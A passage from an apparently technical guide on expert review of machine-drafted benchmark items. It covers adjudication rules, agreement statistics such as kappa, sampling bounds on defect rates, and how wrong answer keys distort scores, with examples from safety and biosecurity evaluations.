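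Items with planted defects can measure reviewer fatigue if the developer spreads them evenly through the batch and gives each reviewer a different order. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 60% would take about 80 planted defects in each half of the batch, so the test is only practical with results pooled across a whole team. Even at CSEBenchmark's pace, one reviewer's share of 143 drafts in the earlier example would take more than eight hours. Spreading that work over several days would be sensible even without proof that reviewers get tired.

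### Items the reviewer can't solve

Some items will be too hard for any available reviewer to solve, but a reviewer may still be able to check the derivation, which is often easier than producing one. One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam asked for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, yet its answer key was −√2. The algebra in the worked solution was correct, but the last step contained an arithmetic mistake. A reviewer could have rejected the key from its sign alone, then repeated the last step to get 2 − √2. But a wrong derivation can be convincing, and a reviewer who couldn't have written it may not notice a missing assumption.

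If an answer key relies on a published source, the reviewer can check whether the source supports it. Huang and colleagues did this for SciFact, an older set of scientific claims with supporting abstracts. Their agent disagreed with 29 of SciFact's labels, and in 12 of those cases the abstract didn't support the label. For example, one study found no convincing link between common variants of a gene and breast cancer, but the claim was that the gene had no association with the disease. Experts then compared the evidence for the other 17 labels and couldn't settle seven, so a source isn't always enough to decide whether a label is right.

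Another option is to split the item among specialists. In the PCR question, one specialist could check the list of ingredients and another the temperatures. But if an item has four parts and each reviewer's verdict has an independent 95% chance of being right, all four are right only 81% of the time. Someone also has to check that the parts fit together. In the DeepFact tests, older programs that split sentences into separate facts and checked them against search results were right 53% to 59% of the time. An agent that kept each sentence whole and read it in context was right 83% of the time. The agent also read complete documents, so splitting may explain only part of the difference.

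If none of this works, the item should stay unverified. Ansari and colleagues had no suitable experts for 14 of CritPt's 70 challenges, so they reported the corrected score only for the questions they had checked. A developer can keep unverified items for later review, but should report results on them separately and not count them as expert-approved.

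## Settling disagreements between reviewers

A second expert will catch some of the first reviewer's mistakes, but the two will sometimes disagree, so the team needs a rule for resolving those cases. The rule affects how many defects remain, how many good items the team discards and how much expert time the review takes.

### One reviewer or two

Take the 2,000 drafts with 300 defects again, and reviewers who catch 80% of defects and wrongly reject 5% of sound items. If reviewers make their mistakes independently and a third expert is no more accurate than the other two, the common rules give these results:

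| Rule | Reviews needed | Defective items accepted | Sound items rejected | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 2,000 | 60 | 85 | 3.6% |
| Two reviewers, and either can reject | 4,000 | 12 | 166 | 0.8% |
| Two reviewers, and a third expert decides when they disagree | 4,258 | 31 | 12 | 1.8% |

Rejecting an item when either reviewer objects leaves the fewest defective items, but it discards about twice as many sound items as a single reviewer would. Having a third expert settle disagreements keeps most of those sound items but lets more defective ones through. At CSEBenchmark's average of three and a half minutes per question, checking about 2,000 items would take one reviewer about 117 hours. Two reviewers, with a third for disagreements, would need about 248 hours in total.

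In this example, the third expert has to settle 13% of the drafts. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* reports a lower rate of disagreement. Pairs of trained annotators listened to recorded patient interviews and disagreed on 420 of 5,164 judgments (8.1%). Reviewers will probably disagree more often on hard virology or exploit items than those annotators did.

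Some checks need only one person. Medical researchers have studied this in systematic reviews, where reviewers screen thousands of papers to find the few that qualify. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* reports that using one reviewer throughout would have missed 9% of the eligible studies. The loss depended heavily on the reason for excluding a paper, so the researchers wrote rules that let a single reviewer exclude papers only for the reasons that led to fewer missed studies. Those rules missed less than 2% of eligible studies and reduced the second reviewer's work by 10% to 50%. A test maker could similarly have one person check for missing context and two people check answer keys.

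### Independent verdicts, then discussion

Reviewers should record their verdicts before they talk. Otherwise a confident reviewer can sway the other, and the team never learns how often the two would have disagreed. Once the verdicts are recorded, the reviewers spend time discussing only the items they disagree on.

Discussion can also catch things that a vote would miss. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* compared ways for panels of radiologists to agree on chest X-rays. Majority votes were more consistent than individual readings, but two panels' majority votes still often disagreed on several major findings. Discussion resolved many disagreements within two rounds. Some arose because a reader had missed something, such as a subtle fracture. If only one of three readers sees the fracture, that reader will be outvoted but can point it out to the others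 in a discussion.

In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum-disease specialists independently classified about 105 cases and disagreed on 12. They settled 5 by discussion and sent 7 to a third specialist for a binding decision. Data-protection rules kept the third specialist from seeing the original X-rays, so the person deciding the hardest cases had the least information. A developer could easily repeat this mistake with hazardous items if the senior expert isn't cleared to see the full material.

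### What counts as a disagreement

Two reviewers can contradict each other, or one can give a verdict while the other feels unable to judge. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, a study of cancer records, a senior hematologist settled both kinds of case between two annotators. The hematologist saw both responses with their evidence, could choose a different answer, and had to check a lone answer rather than accept it by default. The team dropped the question if both annotators abstained or if the hematologist abstained.

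These definitions can change the workload enormously. *HERA* (2026) reports how two experts graded 212 points from the claims of an AI agent that measures quantum devices:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Same grade | 94 |
| Different grades | 51 |
| One expert gave a grade, the other called the point unverifiable | 59 |
| Both called the point unverifiable | 8 |

One expert called a point correct and the other called it wrong in only nine of the 51 cases. An adjudicator who settled only those contradictions would make nine decisions. Under the cancer study's rules, the adjudicator would make 110, more than half the total.

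### Who decides

The adjudicator is usually more senior, like the expert who reviewed every mismatch in CSEBenchmark, but a senior person from the wrong specialty may not help much. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a set of bioengineering questions, reviewers voted only on questions within their own expertise. They could vote to retain, revise or remove a question, and they explained each vote in writing.

The audit covered 40 of BioEVAL's 380 questions: the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly. After two stages of adjudication, the team removed 2 questions and withheld 19 for revision. The defect rate among the other 340 is probably lower, because the team chose the 40 for their extreme results. Without the "revise" option, the team would have misclassified 19 repairable questions as ones to keep or remove.

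An adjudicator should also answer before seeing the key. In an audit of *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models make decisions that fit a character, three experts answered 176 questions without the key. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 questions, and two of the three did on the other 19. A fourth expert then compared the keyed answer with the alternatives and upheld it all 19 times. The keys may well have been right, but knowing them may have influenced the fourth expert. A majority vote would have given the same results without a fourth expert.

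### Averaging the experts' scores

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, experts gave numerical scores to attack plans written by study participants, not to test items. Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan independently. The operational experts came from fields such as terrorism research, intelligence and law enforcement. The team called in an adjudicator when scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or when likelihood estimates differed by at least 30 percentage points.

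The team averaged all four to six ratings, so this adjudicator didn't overrule anyone. If two experts rated a step's accuracy 3 and 8 and the adjudicator rated it 8, the result would be 6.3. Averaging is reasonable for uncertain estimates, but it can't settle an answer key, which is either right or wrong.

The 30-point rule is also too loose for small probabilities. On average, technical experts gave the biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, and operational experts gave them 19.6%. These averages were on opposite sides of the study's 4% threshold for concern, but two experts 17 points apart wouldn't have triggered adjudication. The team used the lower average, which put the model below the threshold.

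The procedure needs a lot of people. Judging from the group sizes, there were about 700 plans and roughly 2,800 to 4,300 expert evaluations, an average of 42 to 63 for each of the 67 experts. To save time, technical experts were instructed in the guidelines not to list missing or inaccurate steps. Reviewers of test items, however, need to give reasons so that someone can repair the item.

### Requiring consensus

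*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) sets a stricter rule for a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts by hand. Even with one reviewer per round, three rounds make 1,626 reviews, or about 108 per person if the 15 writers did all of them.

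Requiring consensus helps keep harmless prompts out of the set that models should refuse, where a model would lose points for correctly answering them. But experts are most likely to disagree about prompts near the boundary between safe and dangerous, which reveal the most about where a model starts refusing. A consensus rule can remove these prompts or pressure a lone objector to give in.

### Accepting, repairing or leaving undecided

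Zhai and colleagues combined several of these methods when they rechecked the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. After outside experts and language models had checked an item, internal experts made the decision. They accepted it unchanged only if they had positive reasons, beyond finding no defect, to think both the question and the answer were sound.

For items that looked repairable, two outside teams independently proposed corrections that didn't change what the question was meant to test. Corrections could also come from models. Internal experts then chose or combined the proposals, and left the item undecided if they still had doubts.

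| Outcome | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as it stood | 668 | 26.7% |
| Repaired, then accepted | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain, with a label for the expertise needed | 689 | 27.6% |

Repairing an item took more work than accepting it. An accepted item needed at least one outside judgment and one internal decision, and a repaired item also needed two proposed corrections and another decision.

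The models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on the faulty items, which raised their scores on the whole exam by an average of 7 to 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the faulty items and from 33.4% to 43.3% overall. The overall gains are about a quarter as large as the gains on the faulty items. This ratio would make sense if about a quarter of the items had a corrected question or answer and the rest, including the uncertain ones, still counted toward the score. The corrected overall score therefore probably still depends partly on answer keys that nobody could confirm.

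### Whether "uncertain" should be an option

Zhai and colleagues defend their caution by arguing that keeping a flawed item biases the test's scores, while leaving out a sound one mainly reduces its coverage. The team can also use the expertise label to decide whom to look for next.

But the label "unverifiable" can depend more on the reviewer than on the item. In HERA, one expert applied it to 24 points and the other to 51, with only 8 in common. The first expert had marked 32 of the second's 51 as correct. "Unverifiable" is a poor description of these points if a different reviewer would have settled most of them.

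The uncertain items in Humanity's Last Exam were also unevenly spread across subjects. Among the items that the experts hadn't accepted unchanged, over 92% of the question statements in mathematics and biology or medicine were valid. In physics, engineering and the humanities, reviewers marked around 70% as uncertain. This was partly because the team attempted repairs only in subjects where it thought experts could reliably check the answers. Leaving out the uncertain items would change the exam's mix of subjects.

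A developer of a biosecurity test would have the same problem with items on unwritten laboratory skills. If those items all end up in the uncertain group, the remaining test is cleaner but covers less of the threat. The uncertain group is still worth having if every item in it has a stated reason and gets a second review from someone with the missing expertise. A team that can't find such a person should say which skills the test no longer covers.

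### Measuring agreement with kappa

Teams often report how well their reviewers agree, but a raw percentage can mislead. Two reviewers who each accept 95% of drafts at random will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two reviewers:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed share of items on which the reviewers agree. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

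Here are two invented batches of 100 drafts:

| | Half the drafts look defective | Few drafts look defective |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers accept | 45 | 90 |
| Both reject | 45 | 0 |
| Only reviewer A accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only reviewer B accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the right-hand batch, each reviewer accepts 95 drafts, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. The reviewers agree just as often as in the other batch, but kappa falls below zero. The low value is meaningful because the two never rejected the same draft, so their agreement is no evidence that they can recognize a defect.

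Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers. *P*ₒ becomes the share of reviewer pairs that agree, averaged over all items. If five reviewers split four to one, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so the item counts as 0.6. *P*ₑ is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all ratings.

### When nearly every item gets the same label

In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models sort 3,133 prompts into requests for working code and requests for knowledge. A label needed three of the five votes. Overall, Fleiss' kappa was 0.876 for the 2,488 prompts to which all five models gave a usable label.

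Two groups of prompts from older tests gave stranger results. In one group, all 473 prompts received the consensus label "code", but kappa was −0.001. In the other, all five models labeled all 320 prompts "code", and kappa was 1.000.

The models agreed almost perfectly in both groups. Young and Moody explain the −0.001 by the lack of variation in the labels. But if the labels didn't vary at all, observed and chance agreement would both be 100%, and the formula would become 0 ÷ 0. So the 1.000 is presumably a convention in the software, and the −0.001 must come from a few dissenting votes. Two prompts with one dissenting vote each, out of 2,365 votes, would be enough.

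This matters for machine-drafted items because most of them should be sound. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that kappa can become misleading once one label applies to more than about 60% of cases. In the 2,000-draft example, where 15% of drafts are defective, the reviewers would have a kappa of 0.53. If only 1.4% were defective, as in AutoBaxBuilder's audit, the same reviewers would agree slightly more often, but their kappa would fall to 0.14. A developer who improved the drafts could wrongly conclude that the reviewers had become worse.

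Some statisticians recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to uneven labels. For the right-hand batch above, AC1 is 0.89. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cautions against interpreting AC1 with the scale used for kappa, where values above 0.80 are labeled "almost perfect". An AC1 of 0.89 also does not show that the reviewers never agreed on a rejection. Publishing the counts themselves is better, and takes only four numbers for two reviewers.

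The choice of labels affects agreement too. Young and Moody first tried four labels, including "mixed" and "unclear", but the models disagreed more, mainly about which prompts were mixed. Switching to two labels raised agreement but made the borderline prompts no clearer.

### Why agreement doesn't make an answer correct

The 0.876 figure measures how often five models agreed with one another, and Young and Moody had no human labels to compare the models with. Human reviewers can also share a mistake, as in DeepFact, where the specialist and the AI agent were both wrong about 16 of 143 claims.

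Adding reviewers helps less when they share blind spots, as with model checkers. In the 2,000-draft example, one reviewer misses 60 defects. Suppose half of those are missed because of a mistaken belief that everyone in the specialty holds. Even if either of two reviewers could reject a draft alone, about 33 defects would get past both, compared with 12 if their mistakes were independent. A reviewer with different training might help more than a third colleague from the same laboratory.

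Reviewers can also agree on which responses are better while disagreeing about how good they are. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, had three experts in chemical and biological safety score 50 conversations for how well a model resisted misuse, and 50 responses for how much harm they could enable. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when most of the variation in scores comes from the responses rather than the raters. It was 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for harm, which is very good. But one expert was consistently stricter:

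| Average score out of 100 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to misuse | 62.9 | 62.1 | 51.2 | 82.5 |
| Potential harm | 46.1 | 43.7 | 36.3 | 60.4 |

The third expert gave lower scores for both resistance and harm. Low resistance scores make a model look more dangerous and low harm scores make it look less dangerous, so this pattern suggests a habit of marking low rather than a more pessimistic view of the risk. This expert also scored in steps of five and never used the top of the harm scale. If a developer set a pass mark of 60 for resistance, the choice of expert could decide whether a model passed.

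The model judge ranked the responses in broadly the same order as the experts but scored them about 24 points higher for resistance and 18 points higher for harm. Jin and colleagues therefore use it to compare models rather than to measure absolute risk. A team can reduce such differences by having reviewers score and discuss the same few examples before the review begins.

Sometimes reviewers disagree because the science is unsettled or because several answers are right. Suppose an item is about how to stop PCR from copying unwanted stretches of DNA. One reviewer would raise the temperature at which the primers attach, and two would lower the magnesium concentration. Either can work, but a two-to-one vote would make magnesium the only correct answer, and models that chose temperature would lose points. The adjudicator should rewrite the item to accept both answers, or add details that rule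 one out. If specialists disagree about the science itself, rewording the item won't produce a single correct answer, and it shouldn't count toward the score until new evidence settles the question.

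## How many items to check, and what a partial check supports

Experts may have time to read only part of a test set. Their findings can still be evidence about the items they didn't read, as long as the team picked the sample at random. Software should choose the items by random number, so that every item has the same chance of selection and nobody can favor the ones that look quick to review.

### Samples without defects

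Suppose experts check *n* random items from a large set and find no defects. If a share *p* of the set were defective, the chance of this happening would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a defect rate of 5%, a sample of 59 items would be free of defects only 4.8% of the time. A team that gets such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below 5%. The general formula is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

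If experts check 149 items and find no defects, the 95% upper confidence bound on the defect rate is 2%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 items with no defects. With only ten, the bound is 26%.

The size of the full set hardly affects what a sample can show, as long as the set is much larger than the sample. Finding no faults in 59 randomly chosen items supports the same claim about a set of 2,000 drafts as about one of 20,000. Random sampling therefore suits machine-drafted tests, because drafting more items doesn't add to the work of estimating what share are faulty.

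### Samples with defects

If the sample contains defects, the team needs a lower limit on the defect rate as well as an upper one. The margin-of-error formula given earlier for reviewer sensitivity also applies here, but it works badly when there are few defects. With 3 defects in 150 items, it gives an interval from −0.2% to 4.2%, although a defect rate can't be negative.

NIST, the US standards agency, describes an exact method for such cases. If reviewers find *x* defects in *n* items, the limits *L* and *U* of the 95% interval are the rates at which

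P(*x* or more defects, if the rate is *L*) = 0.025

P(*x* or fewer defects, if the rate is *U*) = 0.025

The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly *k* defects at a rate *p*:

P(*k*) = [*n*! ÷ (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A spreadsheet can solve for both limits. For 3 defects in 150 items, they are 0.4% and 5.7%.

When the set is large, a partial check can leave a wide range for the number of faulty items. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, used a language model to turn the stated objectives of medical reviews into about 9,200 questions. Two medical students with research experience checked 100 and judged 92 of them faithful to the review. The exact interval for 8 unfaithful questions in 100 is 3.5% to 15.2%. If the sample was random, between about 320 and 1,400 questions in the full set are unfaithful.

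### Small test sets

These formulas treat the set as if it were endless. In a small set, each checked item also reduces the number of places where a defect could be, so the same sample supports a stronger claim. If a set of *N* items contains *D* defective ones, the chance that a random sample of *n* misses them all is

C(*N* − *D*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The upper bound is the largest *D* for which this chance is at least 5%.

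For a test of 70 questions, the size of SecureBio's World-Class Bio, checking 37 questions and finding no defects is enough to show that at most 3 of the 70 (4.3%) are defective. The large-set formula would have required 59. Correcting for the size of the set makes little difference when the sample is a small part of it. For 150 items out of 1,590, the correction narrows the interval by about 5%.

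### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Sometimes a developer only needs to decide whether a batch of drafts is good enough to use, and doesn't need an estimate. Factories make such decisions by acceptance sampling. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* defines a single sampling plan by two numbers, the sample size *n* and the limit *c*. The inspector rejects the batch if the sample contains more than *c* defective items.

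To choose the two numbers, the developer sets one defect rate that is acceptable and one that isn't. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the usual standard is to reject no more than 1 in 20 batches at the acceptable rate and to accept no more than 1 in 10 at the unacceptable rate. If those rates are 1% and 5%, the smallest plan with a limit of 3 that meets both conditions has a sample of 132 items. Here is how often it would accept a batch, compared with a plan that requires 59 clean items:

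| Defect rate in the batch | Check 59, allow no defects | Check 132, allow up to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 73% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.2% | Less than 0.1% |

The smaller plan protects well against bad batches, but it rejects nearly half of the batches in which only 1% of items are defective. For hazardous items, that would waste a lot of good material or lead to many unnecessary full reviews.

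After a rejection, the team can check every remaining item or have the model draft a new batch. It must not keep resampling the same batch until a sample passes, because with the larger plan, a batch with 5% defects would get through within five attempts about 41% of the time.

### Twelve checks among 60 reported successes

In *NICE*, Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues (2026) present a system for reproducing software vulnerabilities. Each reproduction builds virtual machines with the vulnerable software, runs the attack from a script, and checks for a stated effect, such as a user gaining administrator rights. AI agents attempted 110 vulnerabilities, and a separate AI evaluator accepted 60 of the results. The team reviewed 12 of the 60 by hand and found none that the evaluator had wrongly accepted.

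If the 12 had been a random sample, the large-set formula would put the upper limit on the defect rate at 22%. Correcting for the set's size of 60 would lower that limit to 11 false successes (18%), which is modest but useful. In CVE-Factory, people rejected 37% of the tasks that had passed every automatic check. If the same share of NICE's 60 reported successes (22) had been false, a random sample of 12 would have missed them all only about once in 500 tries.

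But the sample wasn't random. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included two cases in which a time limit had stopped the agent before it could report success, though the evaluator judged its work valid. They don't explain how they chose the other ten. Even if those ten were a random sample of the remaining 58, up to 13 of the 58 could be false. If the team picked them because they looked interesting or easy to follow, the result can't be used to calculate a limit on how many of the other 48 are false. The review establishes that 12 reproductions work and is an encouraging sign about the rest.

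The count of zero also depends on what the team treated as an error. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that some reproductions had weak checks for the attack's effect, and that a few passed on local machines but failed in the project's automated test system. Those reproductions can still be genuine, but a test item that passes on one machine and fails on another is defective. A developer should write down what counts as a defect before anyone checks the sample.

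### Sampling each part of the set

A random sample of the whole set may contain very few items of the kind that matters most. Stratified sampling reduces this risk by dividing the set into groups and drawing a random sample from each. For machine-drafted tests, it helps to group items by topic, because a drafting model may be more accurate on web security than on virology, and by difficulty, because the model probably makes more mistakes on harder items. The team should also separate items by filter result, because flagged drafts are much more likely to be faulty than unflagged ones.

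Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, did this for a test of whether AI systems can repair faulty laboratory protocols. They made 2,000 items by introducing one deliberate fault into each of a series of sound protocols, with 500 items for each of four kinds of fault. One kind was a missing step, and another was a reagent or setting replaced by an unsuitable one. After automatic checks, five reviewers with doctorates read 20% of each group, or 100 items per kind of fault. They checked four things:

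- Does the label match the kind of fault?
- Is the fault where the answer key places it?
- Does the reference correction produce a sound protocol?
- Is the rest of the protocol unchanged?

This design supports a separate claim about each kind of defect. If the reviewers had found no defects and the samples were random, each group of 500 could still contain up to 13 defective items, or 2.6%. For the whole set, the limit would also be 13, or 0.65%. But Li and colleagues' description of the review doesn't include the number of defects found.

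Taking the same percentage from every group is simple, but it may leave a small group with too few checks. Suppose that 290 of 1,590 unflagged items concern hard laboratory skills and the other 1,300 are routine. A sample of 150 in these proportions would contain only about 27 hard items, and even if all 27 were clean, the defect rate among hard items could be about 10%. The team could check 75 of each kind instead, as long as it then weights the results by the size of the groups:

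overall defect rate = Σ (*N*ₕ/*N*) × *p*ₕ

*N*ₕ is the number of items in group *h*, *N* is the number in the set, and *p*ₕ is the defect rate in the sample from that group. If 1 of the 75 routine items and 6 of the 75 hard ones are defective, the weighted rate is 2.5%. Dividing the 7 defects by the 150 items checked would give 4.7%, which is too high because hard items make up half the sample but less than a fifth of the set.

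### Checking only suspicious items

A team that mainly wants to remove defects should look where they are most likely to be. The *BioEVAL* audit took this approach, covering the 20 questions that were hardest for models and 20 of the easiest. Experts reviewed all 40 in one mixed list, without knowing which were which. They called for changes to 16 of the hardest and 5 of the easiest, so low scores were a good guide to where the defects were. When nearly every model failed a question, the experts often blamed ambiguous wording, unclear phrases such as "least important", or more than one defensible answer.

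The 21 defects found among 40 questions can't be scaled up to the whole set of 380, because the 40 weren't chosen at random. Of the 359 questions the team kept, 340 had been reviewed before the models ran but weren't part of this audit. If those 340 needed changes as often as the easiest 20 did, about 85 would be defective, but the true number could be much lower or higher. A random sample of 59 of the 340 would have given a much better estimate.

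Removing questions after seeing the scores also affects the results. The best model scored 90% on the 359 remaining questions. If it had missed all 16 hard questions that the team withheld, its score on the original 380 would have been about 86%. Ambiguous questions should be removed, but an audit that covers only the questions models fail misses faulty ones that they happen to "get right". BioEVAL partly avoided this by including the 20 easiest questions in its audit.

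A developer can combine the two methods. Experts first check the suspicious items to remove defects, then check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many defects remain.

### Correcting for what reviewers miss

All the intervals so far assume that reviewers catch every defect in the sample. If they don't, a standard correction uses their sensitivity and their specificity, which is the probability that they accept a sound item:

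corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to AI judges, but the formula works the same way for human judges.

Take the earlier example of the 1,590 drafts that a filter didn't flag. Experts check a random 150 and report 3 defects. Tests with seeded items have shown that these reviewers catch 60% of defects, and a senior expert confirms all three reports, so false alarms can be ignored. The correction is then a division by 0.6:

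| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated defect rate | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 95% interval | 0.4–5.7% | 0.7–9.6% |
| Defective items among the 1,590 | 32 (7–91) | 53 (11–152) |

Before the correction, the developer might have reported that the defect rate was almost certainly below 6%, but with the correction it could be nearly 10%. Repairing the three confirmed defects hardly helps, because about 50 of the estimated 53 are still in the set, including some among the 150 items that experts have checked.

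The sensitivity of 60% is itself an estimate. If it comes from reviewers catching 30 of 50 planted defects, Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance, simplified for a case without false alarms, becomes

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *r*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*] ÷ *s*²

Here *p* is the observed defect rate, *n* the number of items in the sample, *r* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity, and *m* the number of planted defects. The term with *n* accounts for 96% of the variance in this example, so the interval widens only slightly, to between 0.7% and 10.4% with Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples. Checking more of the 1,590 items would narrow the interval, but planting more defects would have little effect.

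False alarms distort the estimate much more when defects are rare. If the reviewers wrongly rejected 5% of sound items and nobody confirmed their reports, we would expect more than 7 false defects in a sample of 150. With only 3 reports, the correction gives an impossible defect rate of −5.5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, but a zero produced this way isn't evidence that the items are sound. Having a senior expert confirm each reported defect avoids most of the problem, and in this example there are only three to confirm.

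The correction can also fail when the checker is too inaccurate or was tested on too few answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the checker's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to the difference between two test conditions, using 48 human-checked answers per condition. The corrected difference could be anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points.

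Imperfect reviewers also increase the number of clean items a team needs. To show that the defect rate is below a bound *b*, the rate of *reported* defects has to be below *b* times the sensitivity:

| Bound on the defect rate | Reviewers catch every defect | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 498 |

These numbers are only as reliable as the measured sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns in customer-transaction systems and reported no failures in one batch. It concludes that, without independent human data, a zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true failure rate. It also warns against measuring sensitivity on one kind of unit and applying it to another, which is another reason to plant every kind of defect.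 Checking more items will not reveal a kind of defect that reviewers never notice.

### When one field stands in for another

The right experts were too expensive for Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026). Their paper, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, is about unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model while leaving harmless knowledge intact. An existing test, WMDP, measures how much hazardous knowledge remains. Their extension, WMDP++, adds safe questions on neighboring subjects to show whether unlearning has also damaged the model's knowledge of those.

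OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sorted the original questions into 25 categories per field and drafted four safe questions for each category, for a total of 100 in biology and 100 in cybersecurity. Three models, including GPT-5.2 itself, then judged whether the questions were correct and safe and required professional knowledge. A human expert also checked the cybersecurity questions and found them relevant, correct and safe. No human expert checked the biology questions, because it would have taken too much time from highly specialized people. Diamant and colleagues argue that the cybersecurity result shows their method and the model judge can produce proper questions and answers.

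That result is good evidence about the 100 cybersecurity questions and some evidence about similar questions GPT-5.2 would write. It can't be used to estimate a defect rate for biology questions, because the sample contains none. A model may be more accurate in one field than the other, and public documentation of software flaws is easier to learn from than unwritten laboratory practice.

The human check doesn't validate the model judges either. If all 100 cybersecurity questions were sound, the judges had no bad ones to catch, so their approval shows only that they accept good questions. The team could have tested whether the judges catch bad questions by planting faults in both fields.

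A partial check of the biology questions would also have let Diamant and colleagues report a measured limit on the number of defective questions, even if a loose one. If a specialist had read a random 20 of the 100 and found no defects, the paper could have reported with 95% confidence that at most 12 of the 100 were defective. With a clean random sample of 39, the limit would have been 5.

The scores of the models before unlearning are another reason not to generalize from this check. Both are small, older open models:

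| Model and field | Original WMDP questions | New safe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, biology | 69% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 66% | 98% |
| Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity | 44% | 97% |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 42% | 96% |

Small models that missed between a third and more than half of the original questions answered almost all of the new ones correctly. This happened even though the drafting prompts asked for PhD-level questions and the judges agreed that the new ones required professional knowledge. The new questions must be much easier, or their wrong options make the right answers easy to guess.

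These scores are some evidence that the answer keys are correct. Llama-3-8B scored 100% in biology, so it matched every key. Any wrong key would have to be a mistake it shares with GPT-5.2, or an answer that the question's wording gives away. Easy questions also suit the purpose of WMDP++, because a fall from near 100% is easy to see. But a model's ability to write correct easy questions is weak evidence that it can write the correct hard ones that a dangerous-capability test needs.

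### From defects to scores

A defect rate becomes more useful to a developer when it is expressed as an effect on the score. For wrong answer keys, the formula is

observed score = (1 − *e*)*p* + *eq*

where *e* is the share of items with a wrong key, *p* is the model's score on the sound items, and *q* is how often it gives the answer in a wrong key. Suppose a model scores 95% on sound items, 15% of the keys are wrong, and the model matches those 5% of the time. Its observed score is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05, or 81.5%.

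If the developer has promised stronger protections for any model that scores at least 85%, this model should trigger them, but its score is too low. With a threshold of 90%, the protections might never come into force, because even a model that answered every sound item correctly would score only 85.75% and appear to be safely below the threshold. Large effects occur in published tests, as Zhai and colleagues' corrections to Humanity's Last Exam showed.

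The developer can rearrange the formula to estimate the score on sound items:

*p* = (observed score − *eq*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

But the answer is only as precise as the estimate of *e*. Suppose the model scored 81.5% on the 1,590 unflagged items from the sampling example, where the corrected defect rate was between 0.7% and 9.6%. If all those defects were wrong keys and the model matched 5% of them, its score on sound items would be between 82.0% and 89.6%. That range includes the 85% threshold, so checking 150 items showed that most of the keys were right but not whether the model had crossed the threshold.

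Wrong answer keys can raise or lower a model's score. They change it by *e*(*q* − *p*), where *e* is the share of items with wrong keys, *q* is how often the model matches those keys, and *p* is its accuracy on sound items. The score therefore rises when *q* exceeds *p*. This can favor the model that drafted the items, because it may repeat its own mistakes. Suppose 15% of the keys are wrong and two models both score 95% on sound items. If the model that drafted the items matches 80% of the wrong keys and the other matches 5%, they would score 92.8% and 81.5%, a gap of 11 points despite equal accuracy on sound items.

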